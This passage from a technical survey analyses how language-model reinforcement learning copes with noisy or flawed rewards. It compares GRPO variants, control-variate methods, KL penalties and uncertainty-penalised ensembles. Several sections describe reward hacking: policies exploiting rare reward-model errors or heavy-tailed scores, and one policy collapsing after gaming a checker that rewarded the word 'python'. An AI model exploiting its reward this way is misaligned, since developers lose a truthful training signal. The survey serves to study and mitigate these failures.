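$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\|u\|^2\big]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2 .$$

The average update is the same for every $b$, so reducing this quantity reduces the variance. Only the first term contains $b$. The best value of $b$ is $\mathbb{E}[r\|u\|^2]/\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2$, an average of the rewards that gives more weight to answers that move the parameters more. Developers usually use the plain average instead.

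In the two-answer example, suppose the policy gives each answer half the time, the true rewards are 10.1 and 10, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A baseline of 10.05 reduces the variance of an update from 25.5 to 0.25, and all of the remaining variance comes from rating noise. The number of ratings needed for signal to equal noise falls from about 40,800 to 400, and no baseline can lower it further.

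A baseline computed from the same group of answers also cancels any error they all share, such as a harsh rater taking one point off each.

### Comparing four baselines

The simplest baseline is a running average of past rewards. It averages so many ratings that it adds almost no noise, but it is the same for every prompt. If the policy averages 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.1 on hard ones, a running average of 0.5 gives most answers to easy prompts a positive advantage, including many that are worse than usual. Kreutzer and colleagues found in translation experiments that a running average was particularly helpful when the rewards were noisy or the reward estimator was poor.

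A value network, as in PPO, predicts the average reward for each prompt. It can pool many ratings, but errors in its predictions leave some between-prompt reward variation in the update.

RLOO's baseline adapts to each prompt without a second network, but the ratings it averages are noisy too. With $G$ answers per prompt, rating noise adds $G/(G-1)$ times as much variance as it would with an exact baseline. That is 33% more for groups of four, 14% for groups of eight and 2% for groups of 64.

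| Baseline | What it subtracts | Effect on independent rating noise |
|---|---|---|
| Running average | One average for all prompts | Almost none |
| Value network | A prediction for each prompt | Little, if it has learned from many ratings |
| RLOO | The average of the other answers | Multiplies its variance by $G/(G-1)$ |
| GRPO | The average of the whole group | Same as RLOO relative to the signal, then rescales each group |

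GRPO is a rescaled RLOO, except that it also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) therefore argues that the important difference between these methods is what they do with that standard deviation.

Baselines can also adjust for differences between users. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a model to write social media posts using likes, replies and reposts from Bluesky. They subtracted each user's average engagement over that user's last five posts with links, so that popular users wouldn't always look like better writers. Subtracting an average doesn't correct for differences in variability, and a popular account's engagement probably also varies more from post to post. The system is a prototype, and they leave a comprehensive evaluation to future work.

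### When the answers are tied

Suppose four equally good answers get scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.50 from a slightly noisy reward model. The scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.007. GRPO gives the answers advantages of about +1.4, 0, −1.4 and 0, the same as if they had scored 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. RLOO would give them only about +0.013, 0, −0.013 and 0.

Noise drawn independently for each score would average out in the long run. But if a frozen reward model always scores slightly longer answers 0.01 higher, and the answers in a group otherwise score the same, GRPO pushes the policy toward longer answers as strongly as it would for a large reward difference.

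Within one group, dividing by the standard deviation scales the signal and the noise equally. The damage comes from adding groups together, because groups whose answers have equal true rewards then count as much as the informative ones. Suppose the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group for half the prompts and zero for the other half, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. With large groups, dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the variance from reward noise about 50 times larger relative to the squared signal. *RAGEN-2* proves more generally that the variance of GRPO's normalised update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

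The simplest fix is to leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, this raised a Llama model's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts. When applied to the paper's own method, which rewards diverse answers, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate but lowered the creative writing score by 0.9 points.

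Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise that keeps the overall scale steady without magnifying individual groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) tried it on a recommendation task in which the reward was the share of people who had named an item. With per-group division, an item named by one person in 40 can get the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One Llama run with per-group division diverged after about 850 steps, while training with batch-level division kept improving. But a Qwen model trained successfully with per-group division once the team controlled the length of its output, so per-group division does not always fail this badly.

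Right-or-wrong rewards are less vulnerable. When every reward in a group is the same, the advantages are zero, and in a group of eight with mixed rewards, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, drops groups with identical rewards. This wouldn't catch the four scores above, because real-valued scores are almost never equal. To filter out such groups, a developer would have to set a minimum spread based on how noisy the scores are.

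### Giving less weight to lopsided groups

Right-or-wrong rewards have a related problem when nearly every answer in a group gets the same reward, because GRPO then gives a single misgraded answer a very large advantage. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposed S-GRPO, which gives such groups less weight.

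S-GRPO assumes that each verdict flips independently with probability $f$. From the share of answers that passed, $\bar r$, it estimates the true share of correct answers, $t$, and multiplies the group's advantages by a weight $w$:

$$t=\frac{\bar r-f}{1-2f},\qquad w=(1-2f)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}} .$$

S-GRPO clips $t$ to the range from 0 to 1, and the weight is zero at either end. The weight is the estimated correlation between the observed and true rewards, and it minimises the expected squared error in the advantages. For groups of eight, the weights are as follows.

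| Answers that passed | $f=10\%$ | $f=15\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 |

Ignoring a single success in a group can make sense. If the policy is right 5% of the time and 15% of verdicts flip, only 23% of the answers that pass are correct. But correct answers still pass more often than wrong ones, so training on enough of these groups would still help on average. S-GRPO discards that signal to reduce variance, and it loses the most on hard questions, where successes are rare.

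Shen and colleagues found that with 20% of rewards flipped, ordinary GRPO learned nothing useful in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. Without added flips, S-GRPO averaged 56.0% on four mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 51.5% for GRPO and 53.5% for Dr. GRPO. The Dr. GRPO figure comes from an earlier paper, and the other two are averages over each method's three best checkpoints. For the two Qwen models, the flip rates that Shen and colleagues assumed were the ones that scored best in their tests, so S-GRPO had an extra setting to tune.

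Their reason for assuming noise in ordinary training is also questionable. They were concerned about flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But some kinds of flawed reasoning succeed more often than others, so these errors aren't random flips, and a policy could learn to use the kinds that succeed.

GRPO can still improve a policy under more noise than this experiment suggests. In *VIMPO*, Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) independently flipped 25% of rewards while training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. After 200 steps, GRPO had raised the average score on four benchmarks from 21.1 to 32.2, and their own method, VIMPO, had reached 35.9.

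VIMPO also subtracts the group's average reward, but it uses the resulting centred reward as a prediction target. For each token in an answer, it calculates how much more probable the policy makes that token than the reference model does, then subtracts the average of this difference over possible tokens. It adjusts the policy so that the sum of these values over the answer, times a constant, matches the centred reward. Each token's value also serves as its advantage in a second, PPO-style update. Individual wrong rewards may matter less because they affect this second update only through what the policy has already learned from many answers, much as a reward estimator pools many ratings.

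The evidence that VIMPO resists noise is weak, though. It beat GRPO by 3.7 points with noisy rewards and by 2.1 points with clean ones, but the clean-reward runs were longer. Kang and colleagues also ran each method with only one random seed, so the 1.6-point difference between these leads could easily be chance.

### Baselines that depend on the answer

An ordinary baseline can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A prediction $\phi(y)$ of each answer's reward would be closer to the actual reward, but subtracting it would bias the update. To remove the bias, a developer can add back the gradient of the average prediction:

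$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\phi(y))\,u\big]+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(y)] .$$

The second term needs no ratings, so a developer can estimate it precisely from many samples.

Several teams reported large gains from such baselines on simulated robots. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) found that most of these gains had other causes. The paper splits the variance into the parts due to the situations the agent meets, its choice of action, and what happens afterwards. Even a perfect $\phi$ can remove only the part due to the choice of action. Independent rating noise arises after the policy has chosen its answer, so $\phi$ cannot remove it.

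In a simulated humanoid, so much variance arose after the choice that even a perfect $\phi$ would have made little difference. Tucker and colleagues then reduced this variance with a standard method. A perfect $\phi$ would now have helped, but the networks they trained to predict $\phi$ did no better than an ordinary baseline.

The code behind the earlier results for one method, Q-Prop, divided the first term of the formula by its standard deviation but not the second, so the two terms no longer cancelled and the update was biased. With this corrected, Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO, the standard method it was supposed to improve on. The biased version had done better than both TRPO and the corrected Q-Prop on the two robot tasks.

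Another team had reported variance reductions of up to a million-fold, but its value network was poorly trained, and an ordinary baseline achieved about the same reduction. The team also fitted its baseline to the same batch of rewards that it then used for the update. A flexible enough network could memorise those rewards and leave the policy nothing to learn from. A third team's code had two serious errors, and its method's advantage over an ordinary baseline disappeared once Tucker and colleagues fixed them.

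Tucker and colleagues expected these baselines to help more when a single action has a large effect on the reward. A language model that gets one reward for its whole answer is closer to this case. A reward model could then supply $\phi$, and human ratings could supply $r$.

### A few human labels and many scores

Suppose a developer wants to know the average human rating of a policy's answers. People have rated $n$ answers, and a reward model has scored those same answers and $N$ others. A control variate combines them, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. Write $h$ for a human rating and $m$ for a reward-model score:

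$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i-\lambda m_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}m_j .$$

If people rate 100 answers at 0.60 on average, and the reward model scores those answers at 0.70 and 10,000 others at 0.66, the estimate with $\lambda=1$ is $0.60-0.70+0.66=0.56$. The reward model's scores suggest that the 100 answers were slightly better than usual, so the estimate is lower than 0.60. If the reward model scored every answer 0.1 too high, the error would cancel. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$ and any reward model, as long as the rated answers are a random sample of the answers in question.

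The best weight for very large $N$ is $\lambda=\mathrm{Cov}(h,m)/\mathrm{Var}(m)$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between human ratings and scores, the variance is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2) .$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.75, so 100 human labels are worth about 133. At 0.9, the factor is 0.19, and 100 labels are worth about 526. The correlation between eBay's star ratings and the predictions of the network trained to predict them was 0.12, and at that level 100 labels would be worth only 101.

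This method can't remove noise in the human ratings either. Even if the reward model predicted the true reward perfectly, independent rating errors with variance $\sigma^2$ would still leave a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. When raters of TED translations scored the same translation twice, their reliability was 0.40. If 40% of the variance in such ratings reflects real differences, $\rho^2$ can't be higher than 0.4, so with one rating per answer, at least 60% of the original variance remains.

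Researchers already use this approach to compare models. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) estimates how often people prefer one model to another, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rankings where earlier results determine which models people compare next.

### The doubly controlled objective

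*Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) used a similar combination to train translation systems on logged ratings. The logs contained only the old system's most probable translation of each sentence. Training a new system to maximize the average of reward times probability on such logs can fail, because the system can raise that average by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, including the bad ones.

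Their objective adds two controls. The first divides each logged translation's probability by the average over the batch, so that the logged translations compete and raising a bad one costs the others. The second uses a reward estimator fitted to the log. With $\bar\pi$ for the rescaled probability and $\hat r$ for the estimated reward, the objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\big(r_t-c\,\hat r_t\big)\,\bar\pi(y_t\mid x_t)+c\sum_y\hat r(x_t,y)\,\pi(y\mid x_t)\Big],\qquad c=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)} .$$

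Lawrence and colleagues simulated the ratings with BLEU scores. The table shows the gain in BLEU on new sentences. For comparison, tuning on full reference translations gained 2.8 points on both tasks.

| Objective | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled probabilities only | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| With reward estimates, $c=1$ | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| With reward estimates, best $c$ | +2.02 | +1.13 |

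Lower variance probably isn't the main reason for these gains. The estimator also scores translations that nobody has rated, so the system can learn to prefer some of them. But the log has no ratings to correct the estimator's errors on those translations. This may explain why translations got worse at eBay when Kreutzer and colleagues used this objective. The translation edit rate, which measures how much correction a translation needs, rose from 57.6 to 64.3.

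### Combining gradients in language-model training

Recent methods apply the control variate directly to the update. Let $g_h$ be the average gradient from trusted rewards on $n$ prompts, $g_m$ the gradient from a reward model on the same prompts and answers, and $G_m$ the gradient from the reward model on many other prompts. PP-SSL, which Shoham and colleagues introduced in 2025, updates the model with

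$$g_h+\lambda\,(G_m-g_m) .$$

The term in brackets averages to zero, so the update is unbiased even if the reward model isn't. But *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, however many reward-model scores are used, the update's variance can't fall below $\sigma_h^2(1-\rho^2)/n$, where $\sigma_h^2$ is now the variance of a single trusted gradient and $\rho$ is the correlation between the trusted and reward-model gradients.

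Their method, ABC-Align, accepts some bias to get below it. When reward-model scores are plentiful, the best version is a weighted average, with weight $a$ on the unbiased update and $1-a$ on the reward model's gradient alone. If $B$ is the size of the reward model's average gradient error and $F$ is the variance limit above, the best weight is

$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+F},$$

and the mean squared error is $aF$. If $B^2=F$, the two parts get equal weight and the error is half what it would be without bias. If the reward model is badly wrong, $a$ approaches 1 and the method becomes almost unbiased.

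Frankel and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school math with GRPO. An exact checker scored a small share of the prompts, and a noisy reward model scored all of them. ABC-Align reached 72.1% with 5% of prompts checked exactly and 75.2% with 30%. PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points lower, and training on only the exact rewards did worse still.

They also trained reward models on a mixture of human labels and labels from other reward models. When the labelling model agreed with people 74% of the time, accuracy was 78% with ABC-Align, 71% with PP-SSL and 66% with human labels alone. But ABC-Align reached 71% even when the labelling model was untrained and agreed with people only half the time. Such a model's labels should contain almost no information about human preferences, so some of the improvement probably comes from regularisation or a change in the effective step size.

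For GRPO, Frankel and colleagues estimate $a$ and $\lambda$ from the same batch they use for the update. They acknowledge that the error formula then no longer describes the update exactly. Tucker and colleagues found a similar problem with baselines fitted to the current batch. Estimating $a$ and $\lambda$ from the previous batch would avoid this problem.

Exploitable errors are a more serious concern because a small sample of trusted rewards can easily miss a rare error. An unbiased update can still correct the error as it becomes more common, if the developer keeps collecting trusted rewards on the current policy's answers. ABC-Align can react more slowly because the reward model looks accurate and $a$ stays small while the error is rare.

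## Do conservative objectives help?

A developer who can't find a reward model's errors can still limit how much its scores change the policy. A KL penalty does this by reducing the reward as the policy moves away from a reference policy. Other methods lower the scores of answers on which several reward models disagree, or train mostly on answers whose scores look reliable.

### Where a KL penalty stops training

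The best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. This is because moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing at the optimum, so $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ must be the same for every answer.

In the two-answer example, training without noise multiplies the good answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Random flips reduce this factor to $e^{J/\beta}$, so they lower the good answer's final probability as well as slowing training. The table shows this probability when the reference policy gives each answer half the time.

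| Penalty weight $\beta$ | $J=1$ | $J=0.5$ | $J=0$ | $J=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | >0.999 | 0.993 | 0.50 | 0.007 |

When $J$ is zero, the policy stays at the reference whatever the penalty. When $J$ is negative, every finite penalty leaves the policy worse than the reference, so the best choice is not to train. A developer who knew that $J$ was negative could correct the rewards by reversing them, but that would not be a conservative objective.

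Rad and colleagues derive the same ordering for GRPO. They recommend the penalty for stability, but warn that it can't turn a misleading checker into a useful one. They ran all their experiments without a penalty, so this part of their work is untested. The penalty could still improve stability a lot. Without it, their model fell from 12.8% to 0.16% accuracy at a $J$ of −0.1. In the two-answer example, a policy that starts at 12.8% and trains with the same $J$ and a $\beta$ of 0.5 would settle at 10.7%.

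The penalty also limits how often the trained policy can exploit an error in the reward model. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of any class of answers by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. An exploit that the reference policy produces once in ten million answers can therefore grow to at most 0.2% of answers, while one that it produces once in a thousand can grow to up to 96%.

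This protection conflicts with the remedy for random flips. Halving $\beta$ exactly offsets a $J$ of 0.5, but it also squares the factor of 22,000, and the one-in-ten-million exploit could then account for about 98% of the answers. A developer has to choose a single $\beta$ for both problems, usually without knowing how large either one is.

### When rare errors are enormous

The limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ depends on the rewards being bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analysed the unbounded case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

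They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as $t$ grows, the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$. They prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can have an average proxy reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the reference policy is as close to zero as you like.

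The proof moves a small probability, $c/t$, onto answers that score above $t$. This raises the average by roughly $c$ or more. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{score}>t)},$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows if the tail is heavy.

Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Moving 1% of the probability onto answers that score above 1,000 raises the average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Moving only 0.01% onto answers that score above 100,000 gives the same gain at a divergence of about 0.002. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of about 15, whether 1% or 0.01% of the probability moved.

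If the true reward itself is not heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't have a much higher true reward. The proxy reward can then rise without limit while the true reward barely improves. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the divergence is close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the penalty can work under some conditions. If the error and the true reward are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks.

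Their tests suggest that heavy tails are not the usual problem with current reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, and 16,000 texts from Llama-7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were mostly close to a bell curve, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

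The assumption that reward errors are independent of an answer's quality is less plausible than the assumption that they are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall as policies optimised their reward models harder, which shouldn't happen if errors are both independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors depend on quality, since answers with large errors tend to have features that people dislike.

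Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can cause trouble. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard bell curve, and the reward model makes errors only on answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1. The errors there are large enough that these answers eventually get nearly all of the highest scores. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore yields a true reward of at most 1, whereas independent errors would let it grow without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because within that range the better answers still need smaller errors to reach a high score.)

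Defenders reply to the heavy-tail result that a developer can cap the reward, and Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. They add that their low-divergence policies are only one way to score highly, and that training may not find them. Capping is a problem where extreme values are real, since a trading agent with capped rewards would treat a large loss and a ruinous one the same. It also doesn't remove ordinary exploits. The policy trained with the checker that rewarded the word "python" still collapsed, even though the checker gave only 0 or 1.

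### Penalising disagreement

A KL penalty charges the same price for moving toward any answer, whether or not the reward model has good grounds for its score. An uncertainty penalty instead uses several reward models and scores each answer by

$$\text{mean score}-k\times\text{standard deviation of the scores}.$$

Suppose one answer has a mean reward of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and another has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Subtracting $k$ standard deviations with $k=1$ gives scores of 0.5 and 0.65, so the policy learns to prefer the second answer. The first scores higher only when $k$ is below 0.4. Some methods subtract the variance instead. With a multiplier of 1, the first answer then scores 0.71 and the second 0.70, so the first stays ahead. The right multiplier therefore depends on both the formula and the scale of the scores.

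Reward models trained on the same data can disagree a lot. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) partly trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze everything except its final layer, added nine more final layers, and trained all ten separately on the same comparisons. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers an answer that scores 2 points higher 88% of the time. The gap between the better and worse answer in a pair also varied a lot across the ten layers, so they differed by more than a constant.

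Some of this spread could be left over from the random starting values of the nine new layers. The ten layers also share everything beneath them, so their disagreement can't reveal an error in the shared part.

Their objective multiplies the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its scores. The policy can move cheaply toward answers on which the models agree, and pays more to move toward the others. If $\hat R$ is the mean score and $\sigma^2$ its variance, they give the best policy as

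$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right).$$

When the variance is the same for every answer, this is the ordinary KL optimum with a rescaled $\beta$. Otherwise it can't be right, because it depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. For the two answers above, $\hat R/\sigma^2$ is 8.9 and 280, which strongly favours the safer answer. Subtracting 1 from both scores changes these values to −2.2 and −120, which strongly favours the riskier one. The exact solution replaces the exponent with $(\hat R-\lambda)/(\beta\sigma^2)-1$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one and cancels any shift in the scores. The experiments apply the penalty directly during training, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

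Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) ran a larger test in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. For each combination of policy and reward source, they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-weighted penalty. The table shows how often the trained policy ended up worse than the reference policy.

| Policy | Source of the reward | Ordinary PPO | Variance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
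| GPT-2 | Ten reward layers | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

Average true reward did not differ statistically significantly between the two methods in any row. The cautious policies varied less from run to run, so fewer of them ended up below the reference.

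Only the GPT-2 row involves the errors of trained reward models. For the other six rows, a language model estimated the range of ratings that people might give a text for its aesthetic value. Training used a random number from this range as the reward, and the midpoint served as the true reward. The noise therefore averaged zero, and the method used its exact variance. Banerjee and colleagues make similar assumptions in their proof that the method lowers the risk. These conditions favor the method, but they exclude systematic errors, which call for the most caution.

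The cautious method's advantage also depends on some answers being more uncertain than others. Narrowing the rating scale from 1–100 to 1–10 made the uncertainty more uniform and reduced this advantage. Ordinary PPO's results had 4.5 times the variance of the cautious method's on the wide scale, but only 1.8 times on the narrow one.

### When the reward models share an error

Combining several reward models in an ensemble removes only the errors that differ between them. If each of $K$ models has a shared error $s$ and an independent error with variance $\tau^2$, the mean score has an expected squared error of

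$$s^2+\frac{\tau^2}{K}.$$

More models shrink the second term and leave the first alone. Their disagreement measures $\tau$ and contains no information about $s$.

Suppose a bad answer deserves 0, but three reward models give it 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92. The standard deviation is 0.02, so with $k=1$ its penalised score is 0.88. This beats the two answers in the earlier example, which scored 0.5 and 0.65. The penalty widens its lead because it lowers the other answers' scores by more.

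In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models for language models, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing among finished answers. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because their members shared fewer errors. But policies still exploited the separately pretrained ensembles in several ways, because all the members made similar mistakes.

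*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a formal version of this result. As an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the best policy for the ensemble's average reward. This is the policy the developer wants if the members are unbiased, but if they share a bias, it is optimal for the biased reward instead.

Ensembles of small reward models can also be poor at detecting errors that their members don't share. In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on its labels. During PPO, they compared the uncertainty of each answer's score with the score's actual error. Disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter models rose with the error, but disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models was only weakly related to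 it, and the correlation was negative on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise. On that task, a penalty based on disagreement among the 3-billion-parameter models would tend to be larger for more accurate scores.

They proposed a measure that takes less compute and needs only one reward model. Let $e$ be the vector that the model's final layer receives for an answer, and let $M$ be the sum of $ee^\top$ over all the answers in the training comparisons, plus a small constant matrix. The uncertainty is proportional to $\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e}$, which is large when the answer is unlike those in the training comparisons. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, but in the experiments this measure also rose with the error.

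One method measures how unfamiliar an answer is relative to the training data and subtracts that measure from the answer's score. This gave a modest improvement over ordinary PPO. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and people, the resulting policy won 33.5% and lost 27.0% on Anthropic's HH dialogues, and won 50% and lost 30% on TL;DR. The measure can detect an unfamiliar answer even when every model in an ensemble would give it the same wrong score, but it can't detect a familiar kind of answer that annotators consistently misjudged.

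### Caution about good new answers

An answer can be unfamiliar because it is an exploit or because it is better than anything in the training data. Suppose a new kind of answer has a mean score of 0.9, which is correct, and a deviation of 0.3. With $k=1$, it scores 0.6, below the familiar answer's 0.65, so the policy rarely produces it. If the developer later collects ratings of the policy's answers, few of them will show that the new kind was good.

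In the 2024 experiment with GPT-2, cautious policies gained only a fifth as much true reward as ordinary ones. Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 policies of each kind to continue film reviews, and adjusted the penalties so that both groups ended equally far from the reference policy. The average true reward was 0.19 for the reference policy, 0.34 for the ordinary policies and 0.22 for the cautious ones.

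In return, the variance of the results fell from 0.06 to 0.012, but failure may not have become less common. If the results are normally distributed with these averages and variances, about 39% of the cautious policies would be worse than the reference, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. But the cautious policies' failures would be smaller.

The 2025 version found no such drop in quality. Its cautious GPT-2 policies averaged 0.34 and its ordinary ones 0.31, a difference well within chance. The two versions used different prompts and numbers of runs, so it's hard to say why the drop disappeared. Together, they suggest that caution can lower quality a lot or hardly at all depending on the set-up, so a developer would have to check with a separate measure of quality.

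Another reply is that the usual penalties are more pessimistic than necessary. Subtracting an uncertainty from each score assumes that every answer is as bad as it could plausibly be. But all the scores come from the same final layer, so changing it to lower one answer's score may raise another's. In their method, AdvPO, Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the plausible final layer that gives the policy's answers the lowest average reward, and train the policy on that layer's scores. They also subtract the reward of reference answers, so that the policy has to improve on answers already known to be acceptable. They prove that AdvPO is less conservative than a penalty on each answer.

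Against PPO, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons and lost 18% on TL;DR, and won 31% and lost 20% on the HH dialogues. Against a penalty based on three 7-billion-parameter models, it won 60% to 33% on TL;DR and about 29% to 22% on HH.

Most of this advantage on TL;DR seems to come from comparing against good reference answers, though being less pessimistic may also help. When PPO used the reference answers too, AdvPO's lead shrank to 55% against 39%. AdvPO also beat a version of itself without reference answers by 74% to 17%, nearly the same margin as over ordinary PPO.

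### Training on the extreme scores

A developer can leave out the answers whose scores are least trustworthy instead of changing the scores. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (ICML 2025). They sampled ten answers to each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, grouped answers with similar reward-model scores, and checked how many in each group were correct. Over ten repeats, the number of correct answers was consistent in the groups with high or low scores but varied more in the middle groups.

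PF-PPO samples several answers to each prompt, ranks them by score and picks from the ranking at random. The "best-worst" and "best-random" versions both pick the top answer half the time. Otherwise, best-worst picks the bottom answer and best-random picks any of the rest. The remaining steps are ordinary PPO.

$R^2$ was calculated to choose between versions before training. It is the share of the variation in average correctness that a straight-line fit to the scores explains. $R^2$ was 0.886 with no filter, 0.922 for best-random and 0.952 for best-worst. Keeping only the top answer lowered it to 0.454.

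This evidence that the middling scores are faulty is weaker than it seems. $R^2$ rises when the scores are more spread out, so keeping only the extreme scores would raise it even if the reward model were equally reliable at every score. A middling score may also be a correct estimate that an answer has an even chance of being right, and the share of right answers in a group naturally varies most from one sample to the next when the chance is even.

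The training results are more informative. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved on its first attempt.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| PPO, one answer per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, several answers, no filter | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, top answer only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
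| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

The fairest baseline for best-random is unfiltered PPO on several answers. Best-random beat it by 2.7, 0.9 and 3.2 points, or only four or five problems on HumanEval and about five on the LeetCode set. Each score also comes from the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same benchmark. Training on top answers alone brought almost no improvement, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO also needs bad answers to learn from.

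Filtering also helped when there was hardly any reward noise to remove. On two sets of Chinese school mathematics problems, best-random raised accuracy by 2.1 and 2.8 points with a trained reward model, and by 1.7 and 0.4 points with a checker that compared the final answer with the correct one. The baseline was PPO with one answer per prompt, so some of the gain could come from sampling more answers. The same caveat applies to a wider test on eight kinds of task with a model from ByteDance's Doubao family. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.3 points on six kinds, but did not improve on science questions or on code, where the method had done well in the main experiment.

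PF-PPO relies on high scores being trustworthy, but a successful exploit also gets a high score. The rare bad answer in the earlier example, which the reward model scores at 2, would rank first every time the policy sampled it, and the filter would select it for training at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the scores became less reliable during training. With best-worst selection, $R^2$ was 0.952 before training, 0.956 in the middle and 0.946 at the end, so there was no sign of such an exploit in that run.

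## When is a cleaner reward worth its cost?

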